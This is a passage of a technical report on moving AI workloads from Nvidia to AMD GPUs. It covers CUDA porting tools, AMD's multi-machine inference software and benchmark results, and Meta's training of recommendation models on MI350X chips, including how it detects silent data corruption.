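Another approach is to keep the CUDA program and replace Nvidia's compiler, nvcc. The best-developed such tool covered here is SCALE, from Spectral Compute, a London startup founded by four engineers in 2018. TechSpot describes it as a drop-in replacement for nvcc, and Spectral Compute says neither the program nor its build scripts need to change. The company tests SCALE by compiling open-source CUDA projects and running each project's own tests.

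SCALE avoids the second copy of the code that a one-time HIPIFY port creates. It could be particularly useful in science and engineering, where many programs don't use PyTorch. *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming*, a paper by SCALE's developers, argues that compilers built for AI leave out fields such as drug discovery and weather modelling. SCALE also translates the program before it runs, which avoids slowing it down with translation during the run.

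A compiler like SCALE can't be expected to solve the problem Meta had with its shared counter, because it would have to detect that the program's method suits another chip and replace that method. A program compiled with SCALE still needs substitutes for any closed Nvidia libraries it calls. SCALE is a good way to find out whether a program will work on AMD's GPUs, but its users will probably have to tune the slow parts afterwards. It is free for research, but companies need a licence.

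### Small teams and rarely used libraries

Meta's results are strong evidence that a large company can move demanding CUDA code to AMD's chips and make most of it run fast, because they come from production models whose Nvidia version Meta had tuned for years. They also show that AI agents can do much of the porting once experts have told them what to look for.

A small company would have fewer resources than Meta, which had its own GPU specialists, help from AMD, recorded production inputs and plenty of test machines. The best evidence on small teams comes from Shan and colleagues, whose small team used agents to repair serving engines. Usually, an agent fetches the published setup for a new model, runs it on an AMD machine, reads any error and tries a fix. One of the team's contributions added speculative decoding for MiniMax M3 on AMD's chips. But these engineers work with the engines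 every day, and vLLM's developers guided them in getting the changes accepted. Nobody has yet published a comparable account of a company with one CUDA programmer porting an old simulation program.

The other large gap in the evidence concerns rarely used libraries. When a CUDA library has no ROCm counterpart, Meta's agents can write a shim, a small piece of code that accepts the same calls and does the work in another way. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many shims the agents wrote or how fast the shims ran. A shim only has to cover the functions that one program calls, so writing one may be practical for a program that uses five. For a program that uses hundreds of functions from a specialised Nvidia library, the agents would have to reproduce much of the library, including its accuracy in unusual cases.

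A company can quickly get a rough idea of how hard its own code will be to move. HIPIFY's scan shows how many calls will convert, and a search of the source code will find PTX code and calls to libraries that AMD doesn't replace. If there are few of these and the program has good tests, an agent can probably get it running within days. Its speed is much harder to predict without running it on an AMD GPU, and a company will learn more by renting one for a week than from anyone else's benchmarks.

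## Whether AMD can serve large models across many machines

A faster kernel speeds up one GPU, but the largest language models run on many GPUs at once, often in several machines. AMD's software can run some models across several machines with MI355X GPUs. In August 2026 tests with realistic workloads, however, adding a second machine improved AMD's results on DeepSeek V4 Pro very little, while Nvidia's best results on that model came from splitting the work across a rack.

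### Why prefill and decode run on separate machines

When the same GPUs handle both prefill and decode, a long new prompt can delay answers already being generated. jianyuh's *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that bursts of prefill stall the batches in decode. Suppose 50 people are each receiving a token every 20 milliseconds, and a new user pastes in a document that takes two seconds to process. All 50 answers freeze for two seconds. The engine can split the document into chunks and run decode steps between them, but then the new user waits longer.

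If prefill has its own machines, decode runs at a steady pace. The operator can choose how many machines to give each phase, for example three for prefill and one for decode if prompts are long and answers short. The two phases can also use chips from different makers. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras and AMD partner to build the world's fastest disaggregated AI inference* (2026) explains that under AMD's deal with Cerebras, prefill will run on Helios and decode on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips.

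The drawback of this arrangement is that every conversation's KV cache has to cross the network. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model commonly used as a test case, compresses its keys and values into 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At one byte per number, the cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, roughly a ninth of what the 80-layer model described earlier needs. An 8,192-token prompt therefore produces about 290 megabytes of cache.

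AMD has measured transfers of 341 gigabits (about 43 gigabytes) per second between two MI355X machines. At that rate, the 290 megabytes take about 7 milliseconds, which no user would notice. Even the data for an 88,000-token prompt, typical of coding agents, would take only about 73 milliseconds.

The software is the harder part, because it has to put every piece of the cache exactly where the decode machine expects it. Quilici and colleagues report that when Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, ran the model MiniMax M3, the prefill and decode machines divided the cache among their GPUs differently. Each transfer therefore broke into thousands of small pieces, each with its own overhead. With only five simultaneous requests, the slowest 1% of transfers took more than 26 seconds. Bundling the pieces cut this to an eighth of a second.

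### Why services spread experts over many GPUs

Each of DeepSeek-R1's expert layers has 256 experts. If the model runs on eight GPUs, each GPU holds 32 experts from each of these layers. On 64 GPUs, each holds four. Engineers call spreading the experts across many GPUs wide expert parallelism.

Spreading the experts across more GPUs frees a lot of memory. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about 84 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs, and most of those weights belong to experts. With 64 GPUs, each GPU can use most of that space for KV caches and so serve more conversations.

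Spreading the experts over more GPUs also makes better use of each read of the weights. DeepSeek-R1 sends every token to eight of its 256 experts. If each GPU is decoding 64 conversations, a group of eight GPUs processes 512 tokens at each step, and an average expert receives 512 × 8 ÷ 256 = 16 tokens. In a group of 64 GPUs, which processes 4,096 tokens, an average expert receives 128. Each GPU then reads far fewer expert weights and applies each one to eight times as many tokens. Shan and colleagues cite an Nvidia test in which spreading the experts of DeepSeek-V3.2 over 16 or 32 GPUs, instead of four or eight, raised output per GPU by up to 2.28 times. The test used GB200 racks and the NVFP4 format.

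Newer models have even more to gain. Shan and colleagues note that large open models have gone from 128 experts to as many as 512, while each token still uses only four to ten.

But the GPUs have to exchange much more data. DeepSeek-R1 represents a token as 7,168 numbers, and 58 of its layers contain experts. If each of these layers sends out eight copies of a token at one byte per number and gets eight results back at two bytes per number, every generated token creates 58 × 8 × 7,168 × 3 bytes of traffic, or about 10 megabytes. A GPU handling 64 conversations would need about 15 milliseconds per step to move that much data for each of them at 341 gigabits per second. A service that gives each user 50 tokens per second has only 20 milliseconds for the whole step, including the transfer.

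Good software sends fewer copies and hides much of the remaining delay. In two-batch overlap, for example, the engine splits the batch in half and computes one half while the other half's data is travelling.

Any group of more than eight MI355X GPUs has to use the slower network between machines, while Nvidia's racks connect up to 72 GPUs with fast links. Some of the gap in the results below therefore comes from hardware, and AMD designed Helios to remove that part.

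### AMD's gains on single machines

AMD made its fastest progress in 2026 on single servers. InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, has tracked that progress with a simple test in which each request has about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. It reports both throughput per GPU and interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives. SemiAnalysis has published these gains for MI355X servers:

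| Model | Period | Engine and precision | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1–26 March 2026 | vLLM 0.16 to 0.18, MXFP4 | 7.7 times as many, peaking at 2,687 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February to May 2026 | SGLang, FP8 | From 1,300 to 6,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 days, by June 2026 | SGLang, four-bit weights | From 20 to 2,256 |

(MXFP4 is a four-bit number format and FP8 an eight-bit one.)

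Much of the Kimi gain came from correcting how vLLM selected AMD's existing fast attention kernel when the model ran across eight MI355X GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* puts the improvement in interactivity at up to 15 times, slightly less than the 18 times the firm has quoted elsewhere. After the fix, an MI355X still delivered only 67% as many tokens as a B200 in a single server. Nvidia's GB200 racks, which split prefill from decode and spread the experts widely, delivered about five times as many per GPU.

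The DeepSeek V4 figure is less impressive than it looks because the service was slow both before and after the improvement. Each user's speed rose from 2.4 tokens per second, which almost nobody could have used, to 9.4, which is still slow for an agent that has to write thousands of tokens. The improvement took 31 changes, including new attention and expert kernels, which AMD developed on its own branch of SGLang. AMD (2026) also claims a more than hundredfold improvement on unchanged hardware.

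Shan and colleagues report that AMD had caught up with the B200 on MiniMax M3 by July, though with its own engine, ATOM. SemiAnalysis found that the MI355X was up to 40% cheaper per token than the B200 in the FP8 version of the test on GLM-5, when both ran SGLang. AMD needed 14 weeks after GLM-5's release to reach that result.

AMD used a smaller group of GPUs for some of these results. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* explains that its InferenceX entry uses only four GPUs. Each GPU then gets matrix multiplications large enough to run efficiently, and exchanging data adds little overhead. This is sensible for a model that fits on four GPUs, but AMD can't use it to catch up with a rack that spreads a model's experts over 32 GPUs.

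### Features that work alone and fail together

Besides separate prefill and wide expert parallelism, a fast multi-machine service usually has four-bit weights and data-parallel attention, in which each GPU handles all the attention for its own set of conversations. Data-parallel attention is especially useful with DeepSeek's compressed cache, because if several GPUs share the attention for one conversation in the ordinary way, each may have to keep a full copy of that conversation's cache.

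In February 2026, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) tested these methods on AMD's MI355X for SemiAnalysis's *InferenceX v2*. AMD had made progress on each feature, but turning on several together often broke the software. They call this a "composability problem". The features touch the same data, so one can pass its own tests but fail when another changes the cache layout or batch size it assumes.

In the worst failures, the system ran at full speed but gave wrong answers. SemiAnalysis checks accuracy with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 running on AMD's chips with separate prefill and decode solved more than 95% of them, but almost none when data-parallel attention was also turned on. AMD has since fixed this fault.

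A second failure appeared when SGLang used MoRI, AMD's communication library, to spread DeepSeek-R1's experts across GPUs. With few simultaneous requests, the model wrote fluent text but scored zero. The cause was an AITER kernel that added up the experts' results in uncleared memory, so the totals included leftover data. AMD patched the kernel in June.

That patch didn't restore full accuracy. With exactly 64 simultaneous requests, the model still scored about 80%, compared with about 94% at every other level tested. AMD blamed rare numerical cases in the kernels that compress numbers, and in July it declined to prioritize a fix. It is unclear whether AMD has fixed the fault since. At 64 requests, about one in seven answers that would otherwise be right would be wrong, and an operator can't easily avoid that level because the number of requests rises and falls all day. A speed test would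 miss the problem, so an operator planning to use this combination should test accuracy at every batch size it expects.

Other software has had similar faults. Quilici and colleagues report that SGLang sometimps put reused parts of a cache in the wrong place when the prefill and decode machines divided it differently. In a test that hid facts in a shared text of 127,500 tokens, the model found 2 out of 128 before the repair and all 128 afterwards. Nvidia's B200 also had trouble with Kimi K3 because vLLM couldn't combine speculative decoding with the method needed to spread the model over several servers. Such failures seem hard to avoid in young software, but more people use Nvidia's combinations, so they find the faults sooner.

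By July, AMD had several combinations of serving techniques working. SGLang's nightly builds for the MI355X included DeepSeek V4 with separate prefill and decode, data-parallel attention, experts spread over eight GPUs, and multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens at once. AMD had also run DeepSeek V4 and Kimi on four machines with experts spread over 16 GPUs.

But Shan and colleagues found that success depended on the model and the layout of the machines. AMD excluded one Kimi setup, which spread both attention and experts over eight GPUs, after it caused a GPU memory fault. Another, which spread Kimi's experts over 16 GPUs with four-bit integer weights, ran only with graph capture turned off during decode. Graph capture records kernel launches so that the GPU can replay them without waiting for the CPU each time. Decode repeatedly launches the same small kernels, so it tends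 to be slower without graph capture.

Automated tests are starting to cover these combinations. In June, SGLang added a nightly test that runs DeepSeek V4 on two MI355X machines, one for prefill and one for decode, in both FP8 and four-bit formats. In early July, it added tests with Kimi K2.6 and several combined features. Unlike a gating test, a nightly test can't stop a bad change from entering the code, but developers will usually learn of the problem by the next morning.

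Customers who manage their machines with Kubernetes, the standard system for running software on clusters, were less protected by testing. AMD helped found llm-d, a project for running distributed inference on Kubernetes. Yet in July, llm-d had nightly tests for Nvidia's network cards but not for AMD's Pollara cards. AMD had planned to add the Pollara tests before its July event, and Shan and colleagues blame the delay on AMD's shortage of test machines.

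### MoRI and the merge into NIXL

MoRI uses remote direct memory access, which lets a network card read and write the memory of a GPU in another machine without involving either machine's CPU. One part of the library, MoRI-IO, moves KV caches from prefill to decode. The other, MoRI-EP, sends each token in a batch to the GPUs that hold the experts the router chose for it, then collects the results and combines them for the next layer.

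On DeepSeek-R1, Shan and colleagues found that SGLang with MoRI delivered two to three times the throughput of SGLang without the split at the same interactivity. LMSYS's *Win on TCO* (2026), a joint account by the SGLang and AMD teams, finds that at 129 tokens per second per user, this setup is competitive on cost with B200 servers running Nvidia's Dynamo and TensorRT-LLM. It also finds AMD's setup cheaper at some important operating points. The figures come from InferenceX, so anyone can examine them.

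The DeepSeek-R1 result is AMD's best evidence that it can serve a large model across machines at a competitive price. However, the model came out in January 2025, and AMD published its first setup combining separate prefill with wide expert parallelism a year later. Customers usually want to run newer models, which AMD has had less time to tune for. Shan and colleagues report that across InferenceX as a whole, AMD's multi-machine setups often did worse than its single servers, or only slightly better.

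MoRI also depends heavily on five or six engineers, who wrote most of its changes. For the second half of 2026, they planned to add support for Helios, store KV caches across GPU memory, ordinary memory and disks, and keep a service running when a GPU fails. None of this was finished in July. The work can also be fragile. Support for two-batch overlap entered SGLang on 20 February 2026, more than half a year later than SGLang had planned, and within days a maintainer asked for its removal because it had broken other tests.

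AMD has reduced the team's burden by using NIXL, Nvidia's open library for moving KV caches. Until 2026 it maintained a separate copy called RIXL, so its engineers had to adapt each of Nvidia's changes. In March, SemiAnalysis publicly asked NIXL's maintainers whether they would accept AMD's code, since they had already accepted code for Amazon's Trainium chips, and the maintainers agreed. A year earlier, Nvidia had refused to help AMD keep up with changes to its collective library.

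Andy Luo of AMD submitted the first change on 15 May, and the NIXL project merged it on 4 June. It supports the MI300X, MI325X, MI350X and MI355X. The code is off by default, and Luo had to show that it couldn't affect Nvidia's users. A follow-up change reached 341 gigabits per second between two MI355X machines using AMD's own network cards. That is about 85% of the 400 gigabits per second for which the current model of those cards is rated.

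Engines such as vLLM can now move caches on AMD's chips through NIXL, the same library they use on Nvidia's. Dynamo has begun accepting AMD's changes too. But by July, AMD had offered to supply a GPU for NIXL's automated tests and the project had not yet added one, so transfers on AMD's chips could still break unnoticed.

### Results with coding agents

AgentX, the version of InferenceX that replays coding sessions, is a much harder test for multi-machine software. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of the requests had more than 88,000 tokens of input, and one in ten had more than 272,000. The median output was only 413 tokens. Almost all of each prompt repeats the previous turn, so a good system recomputes very little. This requires keeping huge caches, sending each request to a machine that already holds its cache, and moving idle caches to ordinary memory and back.

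AMD's two-machine setup for DeepSeek V4 Pro used eight MI355X GPUs for prefill and eight for decode. Quilici and colleagues found that, compared with a single server, it slightly raised throughput per GPU under heavy load but lowered it when users wanted fast responses. One user in ten also waited far longer for the first token, partly because a setting held back new prompts for up to 30 passes through the model so that the GPUs could form fuller batches. The researchers concluded that AMD's distributed inference wasn't yet practical for realistic work.

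Nvidia's racks gained much more. For part of the range, the best GB300 setup spread decode over 32 GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares a GB200 rack with the MI355X at three speeds:

| Simultaneous requests, GB200 rack | Simultaneous requests, MI355X | Cost per million tokens, GB200 rack | Cost per million tokens, MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 192 | About 30 | $0.010 | $0.054 |
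| About 19 | About 7 | $0.067 | $0.092 |
| About 6 | About 5 | $0.120 | $0.127 |

The two cost almost the same when they serve only a few requests at high speed. When speed matters less and the rack can take many requests, the rack costs less than a fifth as much. In theory, expert parallelism helps most in this case, because each expert has more tokens to process. The first row matters most to an operator selling tokens in bulk.

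The next table adds Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M3 to the August results for Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 described earlier:

| Model | AMD setup | Nvidia setup | Compared at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | MI355X, ATOM | 72-GPU GB300 rack, vLLM | 40–60 seconds for a complete response | AMD better per dollar |
| GLM 5.3 | MI355X, SGLang | SGLang | 150 tokens per second per user | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper |
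| Qwen3.5 397B | MI355X, SGLang | SGLang | 90 tokens per second per user | Nvidia more than 20 times better |
| MiniMax M3 | MI355X | B300, two GPUs, TensorRT-LLM | Whole range | Nvidia far ahead |

The GLM 5.3 result supports Huang's remark that the wrong chip isn't cheap enough even if it is free. Quilici and colleagues calculate that at 150 tokens per second per user, Nvidia's tokens would cost less even if AMD gave its chips away and the operator paid only for power and hosting. The calculation covers only one model at one high speed with SGLang. With ATOM, AMD beat the GB300 rack on the same model over part of the range.

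AMD had made large gains on both Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M3 in the simpler test, but those gains evidently didn't carry over to long conversations. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's managers for rewarding engineers who tuned for short, single requests.

They also found two gaps. The first concerned moving caches from GPU memory to ordinary memory. Until version 7.14, released in July, ROCm had no function for copying many separate blocks of memory in one call, so vLLM had to copy them one after another. None of AMD's best MiniMax results involved moving caches out of GPU memory, while all of Nvidia's did once there were more than 20 simultaneous users. vLLM's developers have extended their own cache-moving method to DeepSeek V4 and report 82% more output than when the engine recomputes caches that no longer fit.

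The second gap was context parallelism, which vLLM didn't support with any of AMD's attention kernels in August. Context parallelism divides one long conversation among several GPUs. During decoding, each GPU reads only its share of the KV cache and computes part of the attention, and the engine then merges the results. With 300,000 tokens of context, this can save a lot of time at every step.

AMD's customers can sometimes avoid these problems by running a large model on one server. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. That nearly fills the memory of a server with eight B200s, so Nvidia's customers have to use several servers or a rack. Eight MI355X GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and a good deal of cache. Even so, vLLM was unusable for long conversations with K3 on the MI355X in the week after the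 model's release.

Splitting a model across many GPUs doesn't always increase output per dollar on Nvidia's chips either. Running MiniMax M3, Nvidia's eight-GPU servers produced more output per dollar than its racks, because the program that assigned requests to machines became a bottleneck and there weren't enough simultaneous requests to keep all the experts busy.

### Results from MLPerf

MLPerf Inference is the industry's main formal benchmark. Companies run the tests on their own machines, and other participants review the results before the organiser, MLCommons, publishes them. In the offline test, all requests are available at the start and only total throughput counts. In the server test, requests arrive at irregular times and the system must meet limits on delay.

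AMD submitted no DeepSeek-R1 result to MLPerf Inference v6.0, published in April 2026. A representative said AMD planned to submit one later, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. AMD submitted results for other models running on several MI355X machines in MXFP4, which Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result*. In the same round, a GB300 rack run by the cloud company Nebius produced 2.7 times as many tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 server test as Nvidia's platform had six months earlier. Nvidia credits the increase to software.

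AMD's position looked much better in version 6.1 of MLPerf Inference, published on 16 September. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs had the highest DeepSeek-R1 throughput in both the offline and server tests. Nvidia's largest entry had 288 GPUs, so the AMD cluster was 78% bigger, and its higher total is weak evidence of how the chips compare. The 512-GPU entry probably came from one of AMD's partners. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* mentions record results by partners and describes the company's own entries as using eight GPUs, apart from one model that also ran on 72.

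The result shows that ROCm can keep 512 GPUs working on a large model under limits on delay. It may not show that AMD has mastered wide expert parallelism, because DeepSeek-R1 fits on one MI355X server. A cluster can therefore divide the requests among 64 servers that each run a complete copy of the model, without exchanging tokens between them. That may be enough for a customer who needs to serve many users with a model of that size.

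The only model AMD ran on 72 GPUs, gpt-oss-120b, gives a fairer comparison. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's GB300 led on that model with both eight and 72 GPUs. AMD's platform beat the GB200 on the older Llama 2 70B. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, four GB300 racks with 288 GPUs delivered 99% of four times one rack's throughput. The new Vera Rubin rack was up to 3.7 times as fast as a GB300 rack in the offline test.

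In November, MLCommons published a benchmark much closer to what AgentX measures. MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 sends coding and office tasks with long histories to a running service. NVIDIA (2026) gives provisional figures for its Rubin system and verified ones for the GB300, both running Kimi K3 at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
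| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 101 kilowatts | 60 kilowatts |

Rubin produced about 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 system. The GB300 system served only one request per GPU, so 50 tokens per second was probably close to its limit, and the ratio would be smaller at a lower speed. Nvidia compares only its own systems, but AMD's customers can use the figures as a target. To match Rubin on this test, an AMD system would have to deliver about 1,300 tokens per second per GPU on Kimi K3, with nine in ten requests getting their first token within five seconds.

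## Whether AMD can train large models reliably

Meta now uses tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X GPUs to train recommendation models, which choose the posts and adverts people see. The GPUs train these models about as fast as Nvidia's B200. There is much less evidence about training large language models. It consists mostly of short benchmark runs, one small company's model, and a brief statement by Meta about clusters of more than 2,000 GPUs.

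### Why training asks more of the software

Meta has run inference on AMD's GPUs since 2024 and has deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Zhang and colleagues report that models that can run on AMD's chips make up over 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by the resources they use. But the MI350X is the first AMD GPU Meta has used to train models at production scale.

Training needs kernels that inference never uses. A finished model does one matrix multiplication to apply a layer's weights to the layer's input. Training also requires working backwards through the layer, which takes two more multiplications, one to find how the error depends on that input and one to find how it depends on the weights. Attention and most other operations need backward kernels too.

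Training a model, unlike serving a finished one, also requires fast code for the optimizer, which decides how far to change each weight. Meta uses an optimizer called Shampoo, which trains a model in fewer steps than the more common Adam. Shampoo has to find the eigenvectors of large matrices, typically with 4,096 or 8,192 rows. AMD's library for this, rocSOLVER, could divide the work unevenly across the chip. Its developers rewrote that step, and its speed is now close to Nvidia's.

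Training GPUs also work in lockstep, so if 63 GPUs finish a step in 100 milliseconds and the 64th takes 130, the whole step takes 130. In a serving cluster, a slow machine delays only its own users. Similarly, a wrong number during inference may spoil one answer, but during training it can enter the weights and affect every later step.

Finally, an operator can spend weeks tuning the software for one model that it will serve to millions of people. Researchers, however, run far more training trials than they turn into products, so tuning the software for each one isn't practical. Training software therefore has to run fast on models its developers have never seen.

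### Ten recommendation models on the MI350X and the B200

Zhang and colleagues compared ten of Meta's production models on both chips, using the same number of GPUs and the same batch size for each pair of runs. They measured how many training examples each system processed per second:

| Model | GPUs | Parameters (approximate) | MI350X speed relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 million | 82% |
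| B | 8 | 100 billion | 114% |
| C | 64 | 200 billion | 121% |
| D | 64 | 300 billion | 98% |
| E | 64 | 300 billion | 94% |
| F | 128 | 3.6 trillion | 92% |
| G | 64 | 30 billion | 92% |
| H | 64 | 500 billion | 96% |
| I | 80 | 1.9 trillion | 102% |
| J | 24 | 20 billion | 130% |

The geometric mean of the ten ratios is 101.2%, but the median is 97%, and six of the models trained more slowly on the MI350X. Models C and J pull the mean up. The parameter counts can also make the models seem more demanding to train than they are, because they include lookup tables. Each training example uses only a few rows of these tables, so a recommendation model with 3.6 trillion parameters needs far less arithmetic than a language model of that size.

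Meta allows the MI350X 1,000 watts but limits the B200 to 750 so that it can cool the chip with air. Nvidia's usual version of the B200 runs at 1,000 watts, and customers who run it at that power should get better results than Meta did. Going by the power limits alone, the MI350X did about 76% as much training per watt as the B200.

Meta also lets the MI350X exceed its power limit for a fraction of a second. Recommendation models alternate between heavy arithmetic and lighter work such as moving data, so the chip can draw extra power during the arithmetic and recover during the lighter work. This made training 3–6% faster.

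Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the B200 is more efficient, but say electricity is a small part of the total cost and that the MI350X is cheaper overall. They don't publish prices. Efficiency would matter more to an operator that can't get more power for its site, as in Huang's example of the one-gigawatt data center.

AMD employees helped write the study, and Meta has its own reasons to want a strong alternative to Nvidia. But Meta is also relying on these chips for its advertising business, and the study reports where they fall behind. The results are less useful to other buyers mainly because they depended on so much tuning. For some models, Meta's changes made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port, so a company that only translated its code could end up with much slower training than on the B200.

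### How extra memory made up for slower arithmetic

Equal batch sizes make the comparison clean, but they don't take advantage of the MI350X's larger memory, one of its main strengths. The MI350X has 288 gigabytes to the B200's 180, so it can hold larger batches, which keep its arithmetic units busier. When Meta used larger batches, the MI350X's speed relative to the B200 rose from 98% to 102% on Model D, from 94% to 110% on Model E, and from 92% to 95% on Model F.

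Each increase in batch size speeds up training by less. A model that recommends friends trained 26% faster with twice the batch size, 46% faster with four times, and 51% faster with six. Very large batches can also change how well a model learns, so a team can't simply enlarge the batch until it fills the memory.

The extra memory can also reduce computation. Training software normally stores each layer's results, called activations, for later use in calculating how to adjust the model. If they don't fit in memory, it discards some and recomputes them when needed, which is called activation checkpointing. In a test with a small language model of 1.3 billion parameters, the MI350X could store all the activations and processed 96.4 examples per second. The B200 had to recompute many of them and processed 71.5. The 35% advantage came entirely from memory, and it would disappear for a model or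 batch small enough to fit on both chips.

Meta made training 1.26 times as fast on one model that ranks posts by using a larger batch, avoiding recomputation and placing the model's tables better. Better kernels raised the total speedup to 1.5 times. Smaller teams could try the memory changes without rewriting any kernels.

### Where the B200 is still faster

Matrix multiplications took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X as on the B200. They account for most of the MI350X's 18% deficit on Model A, which relies on the emulated TF32 format. Some kernels that PyTorch's compiler generates also took up to 1.22 times as long.

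AMD's chip recovered the lost time in other operations. Meta's hand-written Triton kernels took 6–52% less time on the MI350X than on the B200, and looking up rows in the tables was usually faster too. Language models spend more of their time on matrix multiplication and have no such tables, so they would probably gain less.

AMD has at least made it much easier to pick a good matrix multiplication kernel. A GPU divides the result matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one of its compute units. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices being multiplied. AMD used to time many kernels on typical shapes and store the fastest ones in a table, but one recommendation model can contain thousands of shapes.

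Its replacement, Origami, predicts the best choice with a formula. Zhang and colleagues illustrate one of the things it has to consider with a result of 4 × 5 = 20 tiles on a chip with 8 compute units:

1. In the first round, all 8 units compute a tile.
2. In the second round, they compute another 8.
3. In the third round, only 4 tiles remain, so 4 units sit idle.

The number of rounds is the number of tiles divided by the number of compute units, rounded up, so two and a half rounds of work takes the chip three rounds. The MI350X has 256 units, so 257 equal tiles would take it twice as long as 256. Origami can choose a tile size that spreads the work more evenly across the units, or a method called Stream-K, which splits the long sums inside each tile so that idle units can do some of the work.

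The formula also estimates how long each tile will take. Loading the next piece of data overlaps with computing the current one, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per tile = first load + number of steps × the larger of (compute time, memory time) + final store

Memory time depends on how much data neighbouring tiles can share. Each of the MI350X's eight dies has 32 compute units and a cache. Tiles in the same row of the result need the same part of one input matrix, and tiles in the same column need the same part of the other. If a die computes square tiles in a 4 × 8 block, Origami's formula predicts that the cache will supply about 81% of the data. If it computes them in a single row of 32, the figure falls to 48%, so the die has to fetch more than twice as much data from elsewhere.

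Origami chooses a kernel in microseconds. On shapes from Meta's models, the kernels it picked averaged 93% of the speed of those found by exhaustive testing. Since its imperfect choices lose only about 7% of the speed, most of the remaining gap with Nvidia must come from the kernels themselves and the missing TF32 circuits.

### How RCCL caught up with NCCL

In Meta's work, AMD's collective communication library, RCCL, was at first half as fast as Nvidia's NCCL. Meta and AMD calculated how fast each exchange could run on the hardware, investigated the shortfalls and brought RCCL to within 10–15% of NCCL.

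Two of the exchanges they improved are the all-gather and the reduce-scatter, which large training runs use to divide a model's weights among GPUs. In an all-gather, every GPU collects the pieces held by all the others. In a reduce-scatter, the GPUs add up their numbers, and each keeps one part of the total.

| Problem | Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all exchanges used too many network queues | One queue for all-to-all, four for exchanges that pass data around a ring | 30% more all-to-all bandwidth |
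| 128-byte writes didn't fit AMD's 64-byte cache lines | 64-byte packets | All-gather and reduce-scatter 2 times as fast, all-reduce 1.2–1.4 times |
| All-gathers passed data from GPU to GPU around a ring | Each GPU sends directly to all the others | 1.4 times as fast for small messages |
| Pairs of GPUs exchanged many separate messages | Send them in batches | 40% less delay in all-to-all on 128 GPUs |
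| Communication took compute units and registers away from other kernels | Fewer channels and more economical code | Reduce-scatter 63% faster, all-reduce 48% |

The packet size shows how an Nvidia design can fail on AMD's chips. The sender adds a flag to each packet so that the receiving GPU can detect when data has arrived. RCCL had inherited a protocol with 128-byte packets, which AMD's hardware splits in two. Each new packet holds 56 bytes of data and 8 bytes of flags and fits in one cache line, so the data and flags always arrive together. The exchanges run up to twice as fast, even though flags take up an eighth of every packet.

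RCCL's performance still depends heavily on message size. In all-to-all exchanges among 128 GPUs, it reached 94% of the theoretical limit with one-gigabyte messages, but only 46% with one-megabyte messages. Training software can hide some of that delay by computing while data travels. In Models E and F, however, exchanges that overlapped with other work on the B200 took longer on AMD's hardware.

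The measurements also stop at 128 GPUs. A ring all-gather takes 127 steps across 128 GPUs and 4,095 across 4,096, so a method that works well on 128 GPUs may not work on 4,096. In ROCm 10.0, AMD made RCCL start faster across hundreds of GPUs and added features to help long jobs survive faults, but its announcement gives no measurements of either.

### Failures and silent data corruption

When Meta began training on the MI350X, jobs failed in ways that had not appeared on smaller systems. The causes included faults in the chips' memory, errors when one die accessed another's memory, and silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without crashing or reporting a fault. Meta has fixed many of these problems, and the share of training jobs that fail has fallen by more than half from its peak.

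Zhang and colleagues say the rate is converging toward that of Meta's Nvidia GPUs, which implies that it is still higher. They don't give either rate. If the peak was very high, half that rate could still be a serious nuisance. Meta evidently finds the current rate acceptable for recommendation models, but most of those jobs are small. Three-quarters use 64 GPUs or fewer, and 99% use no more than 128.

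The more GPUs a training job uses, the more often faults interrupt it. Suppose each GPU has a fault once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, and any fault stops the whole job. A job on 64 GPUs would then stop about once a month, while a job on 10,000 would stop every five hours. If the larger job saves a checkpoint every hour, each fault wastes half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 GPU-hours, plus the time needed to restart. A failure rate that a recommendation team hardly notices could therefore be very expensive for a team training a frontier language model.

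Silent data corruption is the hardest fault to deal with, because nothing stops when it happens. Meta looks for it in several steps:

1. The software computes a checksum, a short number that summarizes the results of a training step.
2. It runs the same step again and compares the checksums. Identical inputs should give identical results.
3. If they differ, it works out whether the chip made an error or whether data merely arrived in a different order, which can change how sums are rounded.
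4. All the GPUs in the machine then do the same work and compare results in pairs. In a machine with eight GPUs, a faulty one disagrees with the other seven, which agree among themselves.
5. The system takes the machine out of service automatically.

Meta runs the same check on new machines before training on them. The check detects more than twice as much corruption as AMD's own diagnostic tool. Customers who rely on AMD's tool alone may therefore miss more than half of the faults Meta's check would catch, and few could build a replacement as easily as Meta did.

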